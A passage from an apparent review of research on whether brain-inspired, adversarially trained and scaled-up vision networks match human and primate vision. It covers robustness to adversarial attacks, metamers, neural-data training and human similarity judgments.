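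Two of these experiments weaken the case that the network is robust because it resembles V1. Drawing the filter settings uniformly from the biological range, instead of from the distribution found in monkeys, made no significant difference. The VOneBlock also predicted the responses of V1 neurons about equally well with and without noise, although the two versions differed greatly in their robustness to attacks. The correlation that inspired the design may also arise because making a network robust makes it more like V1. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarial training, which uses no brain data, makes networks better at predicting V1.

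### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker, for example because they are close to zero or vary at random. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail even though small changes that would fool the network still exist, so the network seems more robust than it is.

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the robustness of VOneNet models. They wanted to include seven of these models in a comparison of many networks, but could not run AutoAttack on them, which they attributed to altered or masked gradients. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, chosen partly to catch gradient masking. Its failure to run is a reason to suspect the earlier results, but does not show how robust the models are.

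The original study had guarded against the same problem. The team averaged ten gradients at every attack step to reduce the effect of the noise. Stronger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero, and multi-step attacks worked better than single-step ones, as expected if the gradients are informative. A wide search for better attack settings lowered accuracy under one attack only from 29% to 26%, while the standard network's accuracy was 0.8%. When the team switched off the noise during attacks on a network trained with it, more than half of the gain remained, and random gradients cannot explain that part.

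Two years before Hoak and colleagues reported their difficulty, Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, managed to run AutoAttack on networks with a VOneBlock. They used small CNNs and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories, and allowed changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, eight times the larger limit used for the 2020 results in the table above. They also tried replacing the VOneBlock with a wavelet transform, a standard mathematical tool that needs no data from monkeys, followed by plain random noise. They tested several noise levels, and the table shows results for the one with the highest accuracy on undamaged images.

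| Network | Undamaged images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneBlock | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| VOneBlock without noise | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets with noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

A network should be judged by its lowest score, because any successful attack proves that it can be fooled. PGD reduced the VOneBlock network's score to 9.5%. AutoAttack is supposed to be the harder test, but it missed many of the changes that PGD found, so its column misleadingly shows the VOneBlock slightly ahead of adversarial training. AutoAttack therefore seems to be a poor test of noisy networks even when it runs.

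By the lowest score, the VOneBlock gives some protection against attacks of this strength, but much less than adversarial training (26.2%). Su and Kempe conclude that the two are comparable only under weak attacks. The wavelets did better than the VOneBlock, which suggests that the measurements from monkeys are not essential. But wavelets are quite similar to Gabor filters, so the result does not count against V1-like filters in general.

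*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) adds a model of the processing that happens before signals reach V1, and removes the noise from the VOneBlock in its experiments on small images.

### Training on recordings from mice

Researchers need to know which properties of V1 matter to build a model of it by hand, but not to train a network on recordings. Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale ImageNet pictures for half a second each while recording from about 8,000 V1 neurons at once. They chose mice because genetic tools make such large recordings possible.

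A mouse neuron's response to a single viewing of a picture is very noisy, and it depends on whether the animal is running and where its eyes point. The team therefore trained a small network to predict the responses from the picture and the animal's behaviour, then used its predictions in place of the raw data. They calculated how similar the predicted responses were for each pair of pictures, on a scale from −1 to 1.

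They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify grey CIFAR-10 pictures and, at the same time, to treat the mouse pictures as similar or different in the same way as the mouse neurons. The loss is

L = classification loss + α [arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²,

where S is the similarity of a pair of pictures and α sets how much the mouse data count. The function arctanh stretches the ends of the scale, so that a difference between 0.8 and 0.9 counts for more than one between 0.1 and 0.2. If the mouse similarity is 0.5 and the network's is 0.8, the squared term is (1.10 − 0.55)² = 0.30. If training lowers the network's similarity to 0.6, the term falls to 0.02. The similarity in the network can come from any of five layers, and training usually settles on one of them, typically an early one.

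At the highest level of random image noise, the network with mouse data was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for the same network without it. Li and colleagues did not test other common corruptions. Their attacks searched for the smallest change to a picture that would fool each network. The table gives the median size of that change over 1,000 pictures, measured first by the largest change to any one pixel and then by the overall change.

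| Extra training signal | Largest change to a pixel | Overall size of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Features of another network (VGG19) | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled similarities contain no information about which pictures the mice found alike, yet they produced at least half of the gain on both measures. As with CYBORG's random maps, much of the benefit evidently came from giving the network an extra task. The real similarities added some benefit beyond this and also beat the shuffled ones on noisy images. The raw recordings, used without the predictive model, gave no comparable improvement on noisy images, so the benefit depends on cleaning the data.

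The gain against attacks is also small in absolute terms. A network with adversarial training tolerated changes of 0.029 per pixel, more than eight times as much. Li and colleagues consider gradient masking unlikely, because attacks that alter only a few pixels worked equally well on all their networks. In the caption of the figure with those results, however, they describe the network with mouse data as more robust to these attacks too.

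Li and colleagues say it is unclear which aspects of the mouse data help. Mice see much less sharply than monkeys or people, so training on recordings from their V1 may lead a network to ignore fine detail. A later study of networks trained with brain data, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, also found that such training improves resistance to attacks, but that this benefit is separate from the networks' reliance on coarse or fine patterns.

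### Training on recordings from monkeys

The brain distinguishes a bear from a car at a stage far beyond V1. Dapello, Kar and colleagues therefore used the inferior temporal (IT) cortex in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2023, first released in 2022). They recorded from six macaques and fine-tuned all the weights of the brain-inspired network CORnet-S.

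The loss again has two parts. One rewards correct labels, and the other rewards similarity between the network's late representation and the IT recordings. The measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which in its simplest form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

X contains the responses of the network's units to a set of pictures, and Y contains the responses of the neurons to the same pictures, with each unit's or neuron's average subtracted. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means the network and the brain arrange the pictures in the same way, even if no unit behaves like a single neuron.

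If a neuron's responses to pictures of a fox, a cat and a car are (1, 1, −2), it separates the car from the animals. A unit with responses (1, −2, 1) singles out the cat, and its CKA with the neuron is (1 − 2 − 2)² / (6 × 6) = 0.25. If training changes the unit's responses to (2, 2, −4), CKA rises to 1, because it depends only on the pattern of responses and not on their scale.

The networks' match with IT also improved for monkeys whose data had not been used in training, so the networks had learned more than the peculiarities of particular monkeys. Across many training settings, networks that were more similar to IT also matched human behaviour better. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain*, the fine-tuned network tended to succeed on the images people got right and fail on those they got wrong. It also identified more images correctly under attack than a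 network of similar size trained without neural data, though stronger attacks still fooled it.

The improvements in behaviour and robustness carried over to images with different statistics, but not to kinds of object missing from the IT recordings. A generic effect of extra training, like the one in the mouse study, should have helped with every kind of object, so this limit suggests that the content of the recordings mattered. The limit also makes the method hard to use in practice, because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and recording sessions with monkeys can cover only a few of them. Dapello, Kar and colleagues therefore call for larger neural datasets.

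*Monkey upload* matches several stages of a network to the macaque visual system to get more from the available data. It argues for going beyond V1 because V1 neurons respond to edges and bars, so their activity changes with the slightest change in the image.

### Whether more accurate networks predict the brain worse

In the decade after AlexNet, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally predicted the responses of IT neurons better. Researchers usually test this by fitting a linear regression that predicts each neuron's response from a network's units, then checking the predictions on new images. For some years, networks therefore seemed to be growing more like the brain simply by getting better at recognising objects, which would make the methods above unnecessary.

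In 2023, Linsley and colleagues found that this trend had reversed. In three experiments, the most accurate networks were worse at predicting IT than less accurate ones. The researchers also used recordings that show which parts of a picture drive the neurons. Networks relied on different features from those IT encodes, and the mismatch grew with accuracy, much as it did for the ClickMe maps.

Harmonized networks did not follow this trend. Harmonizing made them better at predicting the responses of monkey neurons, although the training used no neural data. This is good evidence that the human maps contain information about vision beyond the habits of people playing an online game. But the harmonized networks described earlier were all well below the highest ImageNet accuracy, and no one has yet shown that the most accurate networks would also benefit.

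*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) supports the reversal with a different measure, which compares how strongly each image favours one answer over another for a network and for a monkey's neurons. This similarity also declines as ImageNet accuracy rises. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* found that standard tests of recognition under distribution shift did not reliably predict how well a network predicts neural responses. Resistance to adversarial attacks was the only measure that did, and only on naturalistic images.

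### Reverse predictivity

A network that predicts neurons well may still do many things that the brain does not. The regression can ignore units that do not help predict neurons, so these units do not lower the score. Muzellec and Kar addressed this in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) by also running the regression in reverse, using IT neurons to predict each of the network's units.

Suppose one unit in a network responds to an object's shape, another to its size and a third to a photographer's watermark, while the recorded neurons respond only to shape and size. The units can predict every neuron perfectly, so the usual score is 100%. The neurons can predict the first two units but not the third, so the reverse score averages about 67% across the three units.

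Muzellec and Kar found this kind of asymmetry in real networks. Networks that explained around half the variance in IT responses often contained many units whose responses could not be predicted from the neurons. The units that the networks shared with IT were the best at predicting primate behaviour. The recordings came from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques, according to *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a conference abstract on the same work.

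A low reverse score does not prove that a unit responds to something the brain ignores. The 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT, and other neurons may carry the missing information. Neural responses are also noisy, which makes them worse predictors than network units. The result on behaviour is more persuasive, because units that were unpredictable only because of which sites were sampled should predict behaviour about as well as the others.

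The finding matters for training on neural data because a loss that only rewards a network for predicting neurons would not penalize the extra units, which could still affect the network's decisions. CKA is stricter. It compares the whole arrangement of pictures in the network with the arrangement in the brain, so units that respond to something else lower the score. Li and colleagues matched similarities for a related reason, arguing that a linear readout can hide large differences between a network and the brain.

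Further experiments found differences that a good prediction score can hide. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version that predicted IT responses almost equally well. The researchers used each network to design images that should raise or lower a neuron's activity by a chosen amount, and the networks differed dramatically in how well their images worked. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* tested 38 networks on recordings made while two monkeys either just looked at 1,320 images or identified the objects in them. The researchers expected a closer match during the task, since the networks are built for recognition, but the match was worse.

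Consistent with these results, *Only Brains Align with Brains* argues that the usual scores may be enough for choosing a network to predict neural activity, but that a claim that the network computes in the same way as the brain needs stronger evidence, such as showing that the network reproduces how the activity of different brain areas is related.

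## Adversarially trained networks: whether resisting attacks brings human-like recognition

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples, and the method with which VOneNet and the developmental diet are compared. It uses only pictures and their category labels, not data on how people or animals see. But it teaches a network to ignore changes that people barely notice, so it might also make the network more human-like.

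### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging version of each picture that an attacker could make within a fixed limit. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write this goal as

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ],

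where x is a picture, y its label, θ the network's weights, δ a change to the pixels and L the loss. At each training step, the computer first attacks the picture, usually by projected gradient descent, to find the δ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, which researchers measure in two main ways. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no colour value may change by more than ε. The usual test on ImageNet sets ε to 4/255, or four brightness levels. Under an ℓ2 limit, ε caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. A 224 × 224-pixel image has 150,528 colour values. If each value is on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 spread evenly changes each by 3/√150,528 ≈ 0.008, about two brightness levels.

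Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, except when training data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable for some tasks. In their example, each object belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the class 95% of the time, and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. In this task, any classifier with at least 99%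 ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

The example also suggests why adversarial training might make networks recognize objects more as people do. It makes a network rely less on faint cues and more on conspicuous ones, which people are more likely to see and use.

### Readable gradients

The earliest evidence for this idea came from Tsipras and colleagues, who found that gradient maps of the loss look like noise for standard networks but follow edges and other recognisable features for adversarially trained ones. They also attacked both kinds of network with much larger changes to the image than in training, using an ℓ2 limit of 40 instead of 1 on a subset of ImageNet. Attacks on the standard network produced noisy copies of the original pictures, while attacks on the adversarially trained network often produced pictures that looked like another category.

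Tsipras and colleagues judged these results by eye and called their experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, cautioned that claims about how robust networks align with humans were based mostly on such visualisations. Some human data now support the claim about gradients, since the network that best matched the ClickMe maps in the 2025 comparison was adversarially trained.

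Mathematics explains part of the readability. A small change to a picture raises the loss by roughly the gradient multiplied by the change. The worst change under an ℓ∞ limit moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which adds about

ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + |g₃| + …)

to the loss, where g₁, g₂ and so on are the gradient's values at each pixel. Adversarial training therefore works much like a penalty on the sum of these absolute values.

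Suppose a picture has four pixels, and two networks have the gradients (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0). The squares add up to 1 for both networks, but the absolute values add up to 2 for the first and 1 for the second. An attack with ε = 0.1 therefore adds 0.2 to the first network's loss and 0.1 to the second's. The penalty thus favours sparse maps, in which a few pixels stand out and the rest are close to zero.

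*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument for two-layer networks and a training problem closely related to adversarial training. The proof applies in the limit as the budget shrinks and the dataset and network width grow. It explains why the maps are sparse, but not why the remaining bright pixels fall on the parts of an object that people would choose.

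In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019), Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found that randomized smoothing also produces such gradients. This defence classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the answers. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the match was best at an intermediate level of robustness and declined in excessively robust networks. That study compared each gradient with an estimate of which pixel changes would make the picture more typical of the dataset, rather than with people's judgments.

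### Metamers and other images a network treats as the same

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested robust networks with human participants in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response. If a unit in a network adds two pixels, the two-pixel images (3, 1) and (0, 4) are metamers for that unit, because both give 4.

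To make a metamer of a dog photograph, a computer starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen stage of the network responds almost exactly as it does to the photograph. All later stages then respond nearly the same way, so the network still classifies the image as a dog. If the network ignores only differences that do not matter to people, people should also see a dog in it.

Adversarial examples show that a network is too sensitive to changes people ignore. The network can also miss changes that people notice, as unrecognisable metamers show. Adversarial training directly corrects only the oversensitivity, so it was not obvious that it would make metamers more recognisable.

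About 20 people took part in each experiment and chose among 16 categories. For standard networks, metamers from the last stages mostly looked like noise, and people recognised them little better than chance. Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision networks were significantly more recognisable. Training with random pixel changes of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit came from choosing the changes adversarially, not merely from adding noise to the training data. Training on Stylized-ImageNet did not help either, which shows that a higher shape bias does not by itself make metamers recognisable.

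Even with adversarial training, metamers from late stages remained harder for people to recognise than photographs. The scores may also overstate how closely the networks match human recognition, since people choosing from a list of 16 options can beat chance on severely distorted pictures.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Robustness and metamer recognisability had a correlation of 0.73 across 26 vision networks, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

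Feather and colleagues also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust to attacks. One had a VOneBlock, and the other had filters that prevent aliasing, the false patterns that can appear when a network shrinks its feature maps. The metamers of the network with anti-aliasing filters were much more recognisable. Something about adversarial training evidently makes metamers more recognisable, but robustness to attacks is not enough to explain the effect.

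People tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks recognised them too. Many of the differences that a network wrongly ignores therefore seem peculiar to that network, and adversarial training appears to remove some of these peculiarities.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for more extreme images. Their method makes an image that differs as much as possible from a reference picture at a chosen stage of the network, while keeping the response of one output unit, such as the one for "cup", close to its response to the reference. Maximising the difference in the pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. At a middle stage it mostly changed texture and colour, and at a late stage it tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects.

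Twenty-five people saw each image for a twentieth of a second and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than images from a standard one, but the advantage shrank at later stages. The adversarially trained network's images were easiest to recognise when the method had maximised the difference in pixels and hardest when it had maximised it at the late stage, where the standard network's images were easiest.

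This decline would not have shown up in a simpler test. When Tausani and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activate the robust network's output units, people classified them about as well as they classified photographs. Adversarial training thus seems to make a network's tolerance of simple changes more human-like than its tolerance of complex ones.

This pattern may depend on the type of adversarial training. The robust network in the human experiment was trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size up to 3. Images generated from an ℓ∞-trained network did not become harder to recognise at later stages, but those images were tested only on other networks, not on people. The method also uses an image generator trained on natural pictures, which probably makes all the images look more natural than an unrestricted search would.

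### Small changes that alter human judgments

If a robust network relies on the same features as people, image changes that alter the network's answer should also alter people's answers. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this with pictures from nine animal categories in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). They used several versions of ResNet-50 to design the changes, then showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose a category.

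The network most effective at changing people's answers was adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. When it was used to alter pictures within an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When Gaziv and colleagues used it to shift pictures towards a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes designed with a standard network had almost no effect on people. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, did not work either.

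A change of 30, spread evenly across the image, shifts each colour value by about 20 brightness levels, so these changes are visible. But they are small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures, and random changes of the same size do not disrupt recognition. The robust network therefore contained specific information about which changes matter to people.

The match was only partial, since changes typically had to be about twice as large for people as for a second robust network to have the same effect. More adversarial training was not always better. Networks with a training budget of 1 influenced people less, and those with a budget of 10 needed larger changes for the same effect.

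### Images on which robust networks disagree

A robust network could find changes that influence people and still draw category boundaries in different places than people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* using controversial stimuli, images that two networks confidently classify differently. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), which proposed the method, points out that people cannot agree with both networks, so people's answers always count against at least one.

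In the earlier work, which used small, simple pictures, people tended to side with robust networks against standard ones. When two robust networks disagreed, however, the images were often unrecognisable. Reznik and colleagues therefore used an image generator trained on ImageNet, which produced object-like forms. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's input to minimise

loss = −log p₁(A) − log p₂(B),

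where p₁(A) is the probability that one network gives to category A and p₂(B) is the probability that the other gives to category B. If both are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one falls to 0.1, it rises to 2.41. The search therefore favours images that one network confidently calls, say, a lion and the other a race car.

The team used four strong robust networks, two CNNs and two transformers, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at that strength. They made three images for every combination of two networks and two categories, 1,008 in all. Each image went to ten of the 60 participants, who chose between the two networks' answers.

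The table shows how often various predictions matched an individual person's choice.

| Prediction | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those made to set it against another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those made with the other three networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
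| Another person | All | 81.3% |

The scores are near 50% largely because of the experiment's design. The two networks choose opposite labels for each image, so every human answer matches exactly one of them. If people agree with one network 70% of the time, the other scores 30%, so the pair always averages 50%. An individual network could still have scored much higher. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The real scores therefore show that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, but they don't show that robust networks in general agree with people only by chance.

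The four networks scored only 45.3% to 54.5% even on images that all ten people classified alike. Reznik and colleagues take this as evidence that the mismatch persists when people agree. But the two networks still chose opposite labels on those images, so here too their average score could not exceed 50%.

The 17 other networks are a fairer test, because the team did not use them to make or select the images. On average, they agreed with people well above chance, but 14 points less than two people agreed with each other. The networks agreed with one another 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often.

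The choice of images may still put these 17 networks at a disadvantage and account for some of the 14-point gap. Every image had misled at least one robust network, and networks with similar training may share some of that network's weaknesses. No one chose the images to make people disagree.

The study also did not test standard networks on these images, so it cannot show whether adversarial training improved or worsened agreement with people. Its evidence supports the more limited claim in its title, that robustness does not guarantee human-like categories.

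This claim is compatible with the results of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of the training pictures. Reznik and colleagues point out that it does not directly constrain where category boundaries lie farther out, and their generated images did not have to stay close to any photograph.

Recordings from monkeys also suggest that the benefits are limited. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* used recordings from the IT cortex and V4, an intermediate visual area, to compare how strongly each picture favours one answer over another. Two macaques had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, while standard ImageNet networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys.

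Adversarially trained networks were no closer to the monkeys, though they were much more similar to one another. They also matched V1 better, while Tausani and colleagues found a decline at later stages. Together, these results suggest that adversarial training mainly makes the early steps of vision more human-like, but the studies use very different measures and none tested this idea directly.

### Whether human-like networks resist attacks better

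Conversely, networks that resemble people might be harder to attack. Hoak and colleagues compared 118 networks, none of them a VOneNet, on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack at three strengths: 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 per colour value. They then averaged each network's scores within three groups of benchmarks and calculated how much of the variation in accuracy under attack each group's average explained.

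| Benchmarks | Most variation explained | Attack strengths with a significant relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Neural (match with brain recordings) | 13% | All three |
| Behavioural (match with human responses) | 7.1% | Only the weakest |
| Engineering (performance on distorted or unusual images) | 27% | The two weakest |

These relationships are weak. Explaining 13% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, and 7.1% to about 0.27. The engineering benchmarks predicted robustness best, but most of them measure how well a network performs rather than how closely it resembles people.

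The correlation with accuracy under attack varied widely between benchmarks, and for many behavioural ones it was negative under the stronger attacks. The strongest positive correlations included those for matching V1 and V2 responses to textures and for several cue-conflict scores. The cue-conflict scores rise when a network chooses shape, so networks that chose shape more often tended to resist attacks better. Hoak and colleagues nevertheless describe all of these benchmarks as measures of selectivity for texture, and their conclusion refers to a preference for texture over shape.

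The study cannot show that relying on shape protects a network. Robustness may instead lead a network to rely on shape, since *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) cites earlier work in which robust networks tended to do so more. Also, in the original VOneNet experiments, training a ResNet-50 on noise and stylized pictures should have encouraged it to use shape, but barely raised its accuracy under attack.

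The attacks were also small. The strongest was a quarter of the usual 4/255, because Hoak and colleagues wanted the networks' scores to vary rather than mostly fall to zero. Stronger attacks might change the ranking. Comparing 106 benchmarks at three attack strengths gave 318 correlations, some of which could be high by chance.

Changing a network's training and then attacking it gives more direct evidence. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have gradients that look meaningful to people. These networks became significantly more robust on several datasets, and those with better-aligned gradients were more robust. The approach also improved existing adversarial training methods. Harmonized networks, too, tolerated larger attacks than standard ones. But both methods train the gradient that most attacks follow, so their success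 does not imply that a network would become harder to attack if it matched people's similarity judgments or errors.

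## Large models trained without human data: whether scale closes the gap

The methods described so far all add something to a network's training, such as altered pictures, human maps, similarity judgments, brain recordings or attacks. They might be unnecessary if networks became more human-like just by being scaled up. Developers scale networks up by adding weights, collecting more distinct pictures or showing the same pictures more often, and many of the largest networks also learn from captions. These changes tend to be made together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects human alignment.

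### Accuracy and errors on distorted pictures

Much of the optimism about scale goes back to *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 85,120 trials from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used distortions such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation, and the other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, stylized pictures and the cue-conflict images. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. The team also tested 52 networks, ranging from standard CNNs trained on about a million pictures to networks trained on hundreds of millions, including CLIP.

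The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the 17 sets, but their errors still differed from people's. Error consistency between two people is about 0.39 on these data, a ceiling that Chang Ortega and colleagues also use, and the networks stayed well below it. Most networks made errors similar to those of other networks, even when their training methods had little in common. Networks with 10 to 1,000 times as much training data were often more consistent with people, which is why the paper's title includes the words "partial success".

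Some of that improvement may come from how error consistency is calculated, since it can be high only when the network and people have similar accuracy. A network that becomes more accurate on distorted pictures can therefore gain consistency without making different kinds of errors.

Xu and colleagues reanalysed the same human data to find out how much the results depend on difficulty. They scored each of 65 distorted conditions (one distortion at one strength, with four people per condition) by how far it lowered human accuracy:

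Δ = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on undistorted pictures) / s.

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of being right, and s is the standard deviation of people's logits on undistorted pictures. Suppose people are right on 95% of undistorted pictures and 75% of blurred ones, and s is 0.5. The logits are 2.94 and 1.10, so blur changes the logit by −1.84, and dividing by s gives a Δ of about −3.7. Dividing by s puts blur, noise and low contrast on the same scale.

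In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than guessing, and different people's errors barely coincided. An average over all conditions includes these almost unrecognisable pictures. Difficulty also shaped human errors more than the type of distortion did. Equally hard conditions tended to produce similar confusions, and this effect was almost four times as large as that of sharing a distortion (0.60 against 0.16 standard deviations).

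Networks were usually more accurate than people on pictures with little or no distortion, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. With mild distortions, several networks came close to the human level on the stricter measure, how often they chose the same wrong label as a person. People were still more consistent with one another in which pictures they got wrong. The study does not settle whether CNNs or vision transformers err more like people, because its abstract puts CNNs ahead on mild distortions and transformers ahead on strong ones, but its introduction states the reverse.

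Networks that reach human accuracy need far more data than people do. In one experiment, children aged three to five identified objects in pictures shown for as little as a tenth of a second (Temple University, 2025). The children outperformed the best vision models of the time, except for those with more visual experience than a person could ever have.

### Similarity judgments depend on data and objective

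*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' representations, rather than their final answers on distorted pictures, with human similarity judgments. These included the odd-one-out choices from THINGS that later went into AligNet. Making ImageNet networks larger or changing their design did not bring them closer to people. The training objective and the data both made a clear difference. Networks trained on captioned images or on larger, more varied collections matched people better than ImageNet networks.

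The AligNet study's results fit this pattern. Before fine-tuning, the largest of its three ImageNet classifiers did barely better than guessing on coarse triplets, while DINOv2, trained without labels on a much larger collection of images, matched people best.

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also found that the networks represented some human concepts well, such as animals and food, and others poorly, such as sports and royalty. A network can learn what an animal looks like from pictures alone, but people group a crown with a throne because of what they know about them. The Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* reports that when researchers broke similarity judgments into separate properties, people relied mainly on what an object is and what they know about it, while networks relied more on features such as shape and colour. If the lack of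 such knowledge is the main obstacle, captions should help more than additional unlabelled pictures, because captions carry some of it.

### Varying the objective alone

Comparisons of existing networks cannot isolate the effect of the training objective, because networks with different objectives usually also differ in size, design and data. Chang Ortega and colleagues give two examples of how such comparisons can mislead. Generative networks had seemed to have a more human-like shape bias than classifiers, but an earlier study reproduced part of that advantage by blurring a classifier's input. Another earlier study found that latent diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, matched people's odd-one-out choices no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers did.

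Their own networks, whose closeness to the ClickMe maps came up earlier, kept everything but the objective the same. This works because one network can serve both purposes. A classifier gives each label y a score f(y), and the probability of a label is

p(y | picture) = exp f(y) / Σ exp f(y′),

where the sum runs over all labels. Only the differences between scores matter here. If "dog" scores 3 and "cat" scores 1, the probability of "dog" is 0.88, and it is still 0.88 if the scores are 5 and 3. The overall level of the scores is therefore free to carry other information, and the method uses it for how realistic the picture is:

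log p(picture) = log Σ exp f(y′) − constant.

In the example, the first term rises from 3.13 to 5.13 when both scores go up by 2. Generative training raises this value for real photographs and lowers it for pictures the network generates. The setting α controls how much this counts relative to getting the label right.

On six tests, from judgments of how glossy a surface looks to error consistency, the network that best matched people was always trained on a mixture of the two objectives. That result alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because nine of the 11 networks, which ranged from α = 0 to α = 1, were mixtures. If the six tests were independent, a mixture would come first on all of them about 30% of the time by chance. A further experiment is more persuasive. The researchers took a finished network and adjusted each cue-conflict picture to make it more realistic by the network's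 own measure of realism. The network then classified the pictures by shape more often, without retraining, so what it had learned about realistic pictures evidently favours shape.

These networks are small by current standards. The study shows that changing the training objective can change a network's alignment with humans when size and data are fixed, but not what the same change would do in a network trained on billions of captioned pictures.

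### Image quality: larger networks match people less

Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, found that larger models can match human judgments of image distortion less closely. They drew on a public collection of more than 50,000 vision transformers with different sizes, datasets and training settings. The human judgments came from TID2013, an image-quality dataset of 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, or 3,000 distorted pictures in all. People had rated how much worse each one looked than the original. For each network they tested, the researchers measured the distance between its representations of the original and the distorted copy, then calculated the rank correlation between these distances and the human ratings.

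Larger transformers matched the ratings less well. Repeating the same pictures more often during training also lowered the match, most of all in the largest networks. Increasing the number of distinct pictures from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number shown stayed the same. Stronger data augmentation and regularisation reduced the match, although developers use them to improve networks' performance on new pictures.

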